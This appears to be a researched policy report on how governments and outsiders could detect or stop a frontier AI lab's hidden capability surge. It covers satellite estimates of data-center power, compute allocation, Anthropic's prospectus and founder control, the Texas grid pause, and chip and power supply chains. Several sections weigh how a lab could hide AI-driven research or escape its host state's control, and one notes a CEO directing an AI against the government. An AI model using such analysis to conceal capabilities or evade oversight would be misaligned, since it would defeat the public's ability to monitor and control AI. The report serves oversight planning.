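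Utilities learn about large sites because the owners ask them for power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total electricity use at about 1.3 times its IT power, so Colossus 2 could now need about 1,200 MW. The Daily Memphian, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power*, put the record demand on Memphis's utility at about 3,500 MW.

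To calculate a site's computing capacity from its power, Epoch AI has to know which chips the site contains. It works this out by estimating which companies own which chips and assuming that they install them about three months after the sale. It reports capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's speed. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

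The most exact figures for Colossus 2 came from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its filing for a stock market listing describes groups of chips drawing 210 MW, 220 MW and more than 400 MW, about 830 MW in total. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment to reach its estimate of 946 MW. Epoch's own calculations from the cooling and the power supply gave about 850 and 900 MW, so the filing was probably accurate.

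| Date | What Epoch AI saw | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | None |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 cooling units, turbines not fully connected | None |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines connected | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | One large bank of cooling fans running, another half built | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Third building's roof half finished | 946 MW |
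| February 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW |

Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a 946 MW site about which the company had disclosed nothing, the range would be about 680 to 1,320 MW. Errors can be larger, as when Epoch AI's model put a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at 1,500 MW because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat the work, because the published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

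These methods can catch a company that exaggerates. In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. The site came close to a gigawatt five months later.

### What the images leave out

A company that wanted to hide its capacity could in principle spread the equivalent of Colossus 2 over ten smaller sites, rather than concentrating it as Musk did. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss data centers below 100 MW. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database focuses on large sites and on the United States, so it is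 much less likely to miss a giant American site than that figure suggests.

A bigger weakness is that outsiders cannot see who is using the chips or what for. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates had about 276,000 H100-equivalents, or 23 percent of the capacity it thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The site did not have to grow, and its power stayed at 340 MW. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI now share Colossus 2. Satellite images cannot show how they divide it, or whether the chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new model.

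### A surge that needs more chips

If a lab needed far more chips to speed up its progress, officials could see the buildings going up months ahead. Colossus 2 took less than eight months from land clearing to its first 239 MW, and another eight to reach 946 MW. Very large sites usually take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). SpaceXAI was much faster at Colossus 1, converting a former Electrolux building and getting 139 MW running in just over four months.

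A lab can avoid this delay by renting chips that are already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that others use much of the world's capacity. A rich lab could outbid other tenants for chips without any new construction.

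If a lab were secretly buying more compute, rental prices would probably rise. Todd argues that the price of compute should move toward the value of the work AI can do with it. He put the rent for an H100 at around $2 an hour and thought each chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price has a lot of room to rise as those workers improve. When he wrote in the spring, prices had risen 30 percent in four months after falling by about 30 percent a year. He could not tell whether this was the start of a trend or a blip caused by popular coding tools. Prices reflect the whole market, so a rise would not show which lab was buying.

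### A surge on chips a lab already has

According to METR, faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, so anyone tracking the company's chips would have seen rapid growth but not the change of pace. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic was already increasing its spending on compute about fourfold each year. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that it is hard for policymakers to get a strong sense of how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the labs.

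A software-only surge might still change how a lab divides its chips. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion (about 31 percent of the total) on serving customers and $1 billion on research compute, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend*. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI's totals for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI combine research with customer use, so they would not show a shift between the two.

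If OpenAI's compute is split evenly between research and customers, moving a tenth of the customers' share to research would give its researchers a tenth more compute, and cutting off every customer would only double what they have. A lab may also be unable to reassign some of the capacity that serves customers, because cloud companies run the labs' models on machines they own and sell access to them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

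The AI agents doing the research may need few chips at first. OpenAI disclosed that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who used an average of $3,000 a day, the total would be about $1.1 billion a year, or 2 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, which is too little for customers to notice the loss.

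Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending was doubling about every month. Five more doublings would bring it to about 70 percent of OpenAI's compute budget, which would require huge purchases or severe cuts to customers' service. Growth would probably slow before then, but on these assumptions a lab could hide its agents in the budget for only a few months before it had to choose between running them and serving its customers.

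OpenAI's chart of the spending also shows a steep rise in late July. Willison (2026) guessed that staff had gained access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He wrote this on September 6, three days after the release began, so the clue came too late to serve as a warning.

### Other traces and their explanations

| Trace | Who sees it | How soon | How the firm could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
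| Compute moved from customers to research | Staff, and any evaluators with access | At once | It is preparing its next model |
| Rationed services | Customers | Within days | Demand has outrun supply |
| Withheld products | Staff and evaluators; rivals may suspect | Months later for outsiders | The model is too dangerous to sell |
| Changes in hiring | Anyone who reads job advertisements | Within weeks | It is cutting costs or reorganizing |
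| Cloud providers' records | The provider | At once | Contracts keep its use confidential |
| Unusual revenue | Investors | Each quarter | A product is selling well |

Rationing customers' compute is a poor warning sign of a hidden surge because the shortage is real. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending does not buy the industry enough compute to meet demand, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI's researchers that demand was growing much faster than supply. A lab that cut its customers' limits to free chips for research could truthfully blame the shortage.

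A withheld model is almost as ambiguous. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview on safety grounds, and a lab seeking a secret advantage could give the same reason, truthfully or not.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* data includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements. If AI took over a lab's research, the lab would presumably advertise fewer research jobs. But AI mainly assists researchers at Anthropic, so the company had no reason to stop hiring them when its pace of research doubled. A surge would appear in the advertisements only much later, once AI had taken over the research.

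Cloud providers have the best view from outside a lab. A provider knows how many chips a lab rents and how heavily it uses them. Final training runs keep chips busy more consistently than experiments do, according to Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute*, so a provider might notice when a large run was under way. It would have more trouble distinguishing an agent doing the lab's research from a chatbot serving the lab's customers, because both involve running a finished model. Providers also earn a great deal from labs and have promised many of them confidentiality. However, Google and SpaceXAI rent chips to Anthropic while competing with it, which gives them a reason to pay attention.

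Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is harder to fake than a test score. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Todd attributes the acceleration mostly to Anthropic, which grows faster than OpenAI, becoming a larger part of the total. A bigger problem with using revenue to detect a secret surge is that a lab that kept its best AI for its own research would sell less of it, so its revenue might stay flat. Investors will see more of Anthropic's accounts once it is listed, but they will still see mainly what it sells.

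### Reporting rules and checks on the chips

Governments could require companies to report their computing directly, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did. It covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any data center able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it.

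Colossus 2 has about 22 times the capacity at which the order required a data center to report. At its theoretical top speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 hours. Officials would therefore have learned about the site and about any very large training run there. They would not have learned about a software-only surge, in which a lab might run thousands of smaller experiments while its total capacity stayed the same.

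Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, but it also applies to one model at a time.

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on and that the developer keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check that the saved copies matched the record. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a company could not train on chips that nobody knew about. As far as is publicly known, no government requires this.

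Such a system could tell training, which changes a model's weights, from running a finished model. Inspectors would still need the lab's own logs to learn whether the finished model was serving customers or doing research.

A simpler rule would require each lab to report every quarter how it divides its chips among customers, training, experiments and its own agents, and an inspector would check the report against the cloud companies' bills. Labs already keep much of this information. Anthropic was able to show METR how its spending on agents had changed over time, according to METR's account of its access, which Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long before the company's redactions.

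## Anthropic's prospectus and the money, compute and labor a firm would need

US law requires companies to publish their finances before selling shares to the public, so Anthropic filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026. The 335-page document describes the company's income, debts, owners and risks. Buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so it is better evidence of what a leading lab controls than Anthropic's blog posts.

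### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). By October 31, annualized revenue was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* (2026).

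When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that this inflates Anthropic's revenue in comparisons with companies that leave the fee out.

Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 cost it no cash. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record that increase as a loss.

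Anthropic's business roughly breaks even. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On November 18 it sold shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares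 at the same price. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, which would bring its cash to about $237 billion.

The US Treasury collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, not counting state and local taxes. The table shows how long the Treasury takes to collect an amount equal to each of Anthropic's main sums.

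| Anthropic | Amount | Time for the Treasury to collect as much |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 2.5 days |
| Yearly rate of revenue in October 2026 | $81 billion | 6 days |
| Cash after the share sale | $237 billion | 17 days |
| Spending commitments, some running to 2045 | $895 billion | 9 weeks |

Congress authorized about $900 billion for national defense in fiscal 2026, and Anthropic's cash would cover about three months of that amount. The Treasury borrows about $1.8 trillion a year, so roughly every two and a half weeks it raises as much as the largest share sale in history raised.

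Growth could narrow the gap. If October's pace lasted, Anthropic's revenue would double about every five months and match federal receipts in under three years. Customers would then be spending the equivalent of a sixth of the US economy on Claude. Anthropic told investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower. PitchBook (2026) calculated that May's $965 billion valuation already assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is less than a tenth of federal receipts.

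Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in the share sale, counting stock options. OpenAI's most recent valuation was $852 billion when Fortune (2026) compared the two companies in June. These are market values, not money that either company could spend.

### $895 billion of promises

In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the last payments run to 2045. Common Dreams cited press accounts of an earlier draft that gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable.

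The final bill could be smaller, because some of the agreements depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It could also be larger, because the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more Google chips, and over $20 billion for chips from AMD. Those deals have no fixed price.

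The largest commitments are to a few suppliers:

- Broadcom, about $161 billion in equipment leases
- Google, about $121 billion
- SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion, a figure that also covers Nvidia compute, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026)
- Amazon, about $110 billion
- Microsoft, about $45 billion

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows what customers will want. In the third quarter it booked too little and had to buy $5 billion of capacity on short contracts at much higher prices. It blamed these purchases for its operating loss. Booking too much would be worse. Amodei said on a podcast early in the year that the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold.

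These contracts matter to the scenarios because they give a lab a reason to keep selling. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would still owe Google and Amazon the same amount every year, but would have less revenue to pay it with.

### Owned and rented chips

A lab that owns its chips can keep running them if a supplier turns hostile, at least until they wear out, while a lab that rents chips needs the owner's continued permission to use them.

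| Lab | Where its chips come from | Who could cut it off | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of them | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, and the owners of leased chips | Seven founders, voting together |
| OpenAI | Owns very few | Microsoft and its other cloud providers | A nonprofit parent that appoints the board |
| Google | Designs its own and runs its own data centers | Chip factories, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which could stop new deliveries | Two founders, through special shares |
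| SpaceXAI | Owns the Colossus sites and leases some equipment | Nvidia, which could stop new deliveries, and the leasing companies | Elon Musk |

Anthropic is the most exposed of the four on paper, because the companies that rent it computing capacity are also its competitors. Under the May version of its contract with SpaceXAI, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus sites until 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital (2026). If SpaceXAI left, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large number of chips in a market with few to spare.

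Anthropic's leases from Broadcom are financed with debt. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion and the second $63 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would presumably want to take the chips.

A cloud provider would give up a great deal of money by cutting Anthropic off. Google has invested about $23 billion in the company and promised $20 billion more, and it expects to collect $121 billion from Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 by reselling Claude, so Anthropic would lose customers as well as chips if they cut it off. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three could favor their own models.

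OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which held 27 percent of the company in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

Anthropic rents chips mainly from American companies that have far more to lose than it does from defying a court. Officials in the host state could stop most of Anthropic's work by ordering four or five of these companies to suspend service, without entering any of Anthropic's buildings. Google and SpaceXAI run their own machines, so officials would have to act against those firms directly, or against their sites and power supply.

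### Seven founders and their plans for Claude

Anthropic's seven co-founders will each hold about 3.2 percent of its ordinary shares after the sale. Through a jointly owned company, they also hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The shares that the seven technology companies bought generally carry no votes.

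The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of the board. Anthropic designed it to be independent of the founders and to keep profit from overriding the company's public mission. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds power. A chief executive who wanted to turn Anthropic's AI against the government would need at least three allies to be sure of the founders' vote, though he might be able to give an AI orders without a vote.

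According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Mowshowitz says the company's central business plan is "closing the loop," meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would unilaterally delay its next model by at least six weeks.

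### The hours of 30,000 agents

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work as of August, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). If that many ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week (30,000 × 168). Matching those hours would take 126,000 employees working 40 hours a week, about 24 times Anthropic's staff of 5,300.

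An hour of an agent's time is sometimes worth more than an hour of a person's, since an agent can write in minutes a program that would take an engineer all afternoon. Often it is worth much less, because agents wait for other programs to finish, repeat one another's work and follow bad ideas for hours, and people have to check the results. Anthropic says about 90 percent of its research and development involves collaboration with Claude, in which the model does large pieces of work under close human direction. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so if one agent cannot tell a promising experiment from a dull one, a thousand copies will not help much.

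If an agent-hour were worth a tenth of a skilled person's hour, the agents would do the work of 12,600 people, more than twice as many as the company employs. METR's guess that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times suggests that the true value of an agent-hour is modest, although a shortage of chips for experiments could also explain why the speedup was not larger.

The federal government employs roughly two million civilians outside the Postal Service and has about 1.3 million troops on active duty. By hours alone, Anthropic's agents amount to about 4 percent of that workforce. The share could rise quickly because agents are cheap. Todd estimates that all the world's compute could run about 100 million AI workers with GPT-5's abilities, or ten on each H100. At that rate, Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, could run about 2.8 million at once. Renting the whole site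 at $2 an hour per chip would cost less than $5 billion a year. The real number of agents would be lower because Anthropic's newer models need more computing power than GPT-5. Anthropic would also have to take any chips it gave to agents away from customers or experiments.

Much of the government's work would remain out of a firm's reach. The largest civilian department, Veterans Affairs, runs hospitals, and other government employees guard prisons or inspect ships. Officials also have legal authority, which a firm cannot gain by adding labor. To replace these employees and officials, a firm would need robots as well as software, or the government would have to hand over its authority.

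### What a stock listing reveals

Other companies' filings contained a lot of information about Anthropic even before its listing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 US securities filings that named it between January 1 and July 17. A listing adds audited accounts, quarterly results and a legal duty to tell investors about major contracts and risks. OpenAI has filed a prospectus only confidentially, according to PitchBook, so outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison. Google's and SpaceXAI's AI businesses are part of larger listed companies, so their costs are hard to separate from the rest.

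Quarterly accounts could reveal a hidden surge, though only after a delay. Anthropic's compute costs were 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the company moved many of its chips from customers to research, revenue would fall while compute costs stayed the same, and that percentage would jump. Listed companies have about six weeks after a quarter ends to publish results, so a shift at the start of a quarter could stay hidden for more than four months.

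The accounts will not show how Anthropic divides its chips or how capable its unreleased models are, which is the information that matters most to officials. A listed US company must report certain events, such as a serious hack of its systems, within four business days, but finishing a much stronger model is not one of those events.

Shareholders will have little power to demand more. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

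The essay in Common Dreams argued that Congress should have stopped the sale until it had created a licensing system for advanced AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews prospectuses, can delay a sale but cannot block one on the grounds that the product is dangerous. The essay also warned that once pension funds held the shares, millions of investors would resist any attempt to slow AI down. In the first test of that prediction, however, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs investors far less than a ban on training would.

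### How long a lab could last without investors

Anthropic could probably pay its bills for the next year from sales. Its third-quarter operating costs were about $17.5 billion, including $10 billion for compute and the $2 billion donation charge. The remaining $5.5 billion comes to $22 billion over a year. Adding the $70 billion of commitments due gives about $92 billion, 14 percent above October's annualized revenue. Costs such as cloud companies' fees would rise with sales, so the break-even point is higher, but Anthropic could reach it within months if it kept growing at anything like its recent pace.

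On the same figures, if the company stopped selling and used every chip it could for research, it would have no revenue and yearly costs of $92 billion. Its $237 billion would last about two and a half years, or closer to two if costs kept rising. The founders have the votes to do this over shareholders' objections. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop a months-long surge in software progress, provided the companies that rent out the chips keep supplying them.

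Anthropic would need much more money to build factories and robots, or to keep buying chips on the scale it has planned. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) estimates that the company has enough money to last a few years, after which raising more becomes harder. Blackstone, which helps finance its chips, expects rating agencies to put Anthropic's debt just below investment grade, which would make borrowing more expensive. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected Anthropic to have one or two more profitable quarters and then return to losses.

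Google is the only one of the four with another business large enough to pay for its AI. Its parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. But even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

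## The Texas grid pause and a firm's dependence on land, power and chips

A lab with enough money still needs land for its data centers and electricity to run them, and a government can refuse it both, as Texas did in August 2026. Only Virginia has more working data centers than Texas, and *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States is due to take place there. State governments issue many of the permits that a data center needs.

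### What Texas stopped

On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main power grid, and barred all of them from moving forward until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), over five times the highest demand the grid had ever met. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

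Developers often apply at several sites and build at one, so the queue overstated future demand. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put only 204 projects, totaling 66.4 GW, in its top tier. It excluded 373 projects, totaling 302.2 GW, from its first group study of large power users.

Abbott imposed the pause without a new law or a court order. ERCOT postponed the group study the same day and stopped approving new connections for data centers of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. But it said it had no authority over smaller sites, or over projects that built their own power plants and stayed off its grid, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). About 50 Texas counties also lie outside ERCOT's region, as The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data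 Center Interconnections* (2026) notes.

On September 21 Abbott closed most of these gaps by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects. A site with its own gas turbines still needs an air permit, so the order also applied to companies that had expected to avoid the delay, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026).

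Enforcement was poor at first. Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The agency said it had suspended those permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that the agency then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

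The permit pause ended by November 16, eight weeks after it began. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon had an air permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, its base in South Texas. The grid pause has lasted longer, and as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it.

The audit has given officials information they lacked. It included more than 250 questions, and Abbott told the agencies to find out who owns and controls each project. By December 3, 95 percent of the projects had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present its findings to the state's utility commission on December 17.

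Abbott will not act on them, because he lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers until the legislature passes stricter laws. She takes office on January 19, and the legislature sits until May 2027. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate that about 25 GW of projects are under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW have permits. Hinojosa has said her moratorium would apply to new permits, so it would not affect those projects.

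Elon Musk's spending did not prevent this. He gave at least $224 million to Republican efforts in Texas, according to CNBC figures that Bickerton cites, and his candidates for governor and senator both lost. In November the commissioners of Cameron County, where Starbase is, refused to advance a tax break for SpaceX's data center, according to Texas Public Radio's *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he expected the new governor to be "quite moderate."

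Texas held up new grid connections for nearly four months, about as long as a leading lab usually stays ahead of its rivals. Other governments can do the same. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. But Governor Abbott was worried about water and electricity bills, and he did not try to switch off any data center already running. A lab could have kept improving its software on existing chips throughout the pause.

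Senate Bill 6 does apply to some operating sites in Texas. It requires large users without critical functions to accept being cut off when ERCOT has to shed demand to save the grid, according to Utility Dive. The requirement covers users that connect to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The law is meant for emergencies, but the switches it requires would also work to cut off a firm in a dispute with the state.

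### Private power plants

Many developers were building their own power plants before Abbott acted, because a grid connection can take years. Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reported in August that about 60 planned data centers would have 97 GW of their own generating capacity. Only about 2 GW was running, mostly at SpaceXAI's sites. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for more than 10 GW of such power. By the autumn, the announced total had passed 100 GW and running capacity had nearly doubled since June, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*.

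Most of these plants burn gas. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) reports that the three leading makers of gas turbines have long order backlogs, so developers are turning to piston engines and smaller turbines based on aircraft designs. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks developers have overcome the turbine shortage more easily than many feared. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect private plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. But Global Energy Monitor, the source of Down To Earth's figures, says it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals will get built.

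A private gas plant protects a lab from the grid operator but makes it depend on its gas supplier. Few sites can store much gas, so a generator stops soon after its pipeline supply is cut off. The Railroad Commission, a state agency, regulates pipelines that stay within Texas, and a federal commission regulates those that cross state lines.

Turbines also attract lawsuits. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued over the Mississippi turbines that power SpaceXAI's data center just across the border in Memphis. Because the turbines are there, the company has to answer to regulators in two states and to a federal court.

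### How long a cluster would last

A working cluster also depends on companies in several other countries. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits on silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

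The table shows which governments could interrupt each link. The last column gives rough estimates for a large American site running at full power.

| Link | Governments with leverage | What a firm could store | How long a running cluster would last without new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Finished chips | Years |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan, and the United States through its control of equipment | Finished chips | Years |
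| Lithography machines | Netherlands, United States | Nothing useful unless it owns a chip factory | Years |
| Memory | South Korea, United States | Finished chips with memory attached | Years |
| Transformers | United States, South Korea, Germany, Japan | A few spares | Decades, but one failure could idle part of a site for a year or more |
| Gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Spare engines and parts | About three years before a major overhaul |
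| Grid electricity | United States and its member states | Batteries, and diesel for a day or two | Seconds without backup |
| Natural gas | United States and its member states | Very little | Minutes to hours |
| Water | Cities, counties and states | A tank holding about a day's supply | Days if the site cools by evaporation, months if its pipes are sealed |
| Fiber-optic cable | United States | Satellite links as a backup | Research could continue, but customers would lose service |

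If a government cut off a lab's supply of new chips, the lab could keep running for a long time on the chips it already had. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 that a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and that faulty chips or memory caused 220 of them. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some faults clear after a restart.

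A cluster that lost 9 percent of its chips a year and got no replacements would still have three quarters of them after three years and about half after seven. Google and Microsoft assume in their accounts that a server lasts six years. A lab cut off from new chips would fall behind its rivals long before its existing chips wore out. If it had a fifth of the world's AI compute, like the fictional OpenBrain after mid-2027, and everyone else's compute doubled each year, its share would fall to about 6 percent after two years. Its software would have to improve much faster than its rivals' to make up the difference.

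Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, shows what an embargo does to a firm that prepares for it. In May 2020 the US government began requiring chip factories anywhere in the world to get a license before making Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Although Huawei had stockpiled chips, its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021. It survived and later got advanced chips from a Chinese factory, but it had its own government's support, which a firm trying to escape its host state would lack.

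Cutting off electricity would constrain a firm much faster than cutting off chips. Without grid power, diesel generators supplying the 1,200 MW that Colossus 2 could need would burn about two million gallons a day, or roughly 250 tanker trucks, and a month's supply would be 60 million gallons. Officials could stop the trucks. Control over the slower constraints, such as chips, is spread among Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. For an American site, federal and state governments control nearly all the faster ones.

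SpaceX hopes to make its own chips. It has begun work on a factory called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, which could eventually cost $119 billion, according to *What a blue Texas means for Elon Musk's future* (Mesa, 2026). Terafab would make the company less dependent on Taiwan, but to make chips as advanced as TSMC's it would need the same Dutch machines that TSMC uses. Texas has arranged more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's companies, mostly for this factory, and Hinojosa's office will now oversee those incentives. Forethought's Tom Davidson has tried to work out whether AI could speed up the building of such factories.

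### Export rules and the move abroad

A lab could try to escape its host state by building in another country, but the American government also controls much of that option because it decides who may receive advanced chips.

Since October 2022 the US government has required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to much of the Middle East. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, as they did in Huawei's case. In its last days the Biden administration wrote a broader rule that would have limited most countries' purchases. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated large exports deal by deal. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China case by case, rather than presume it would refuse them.

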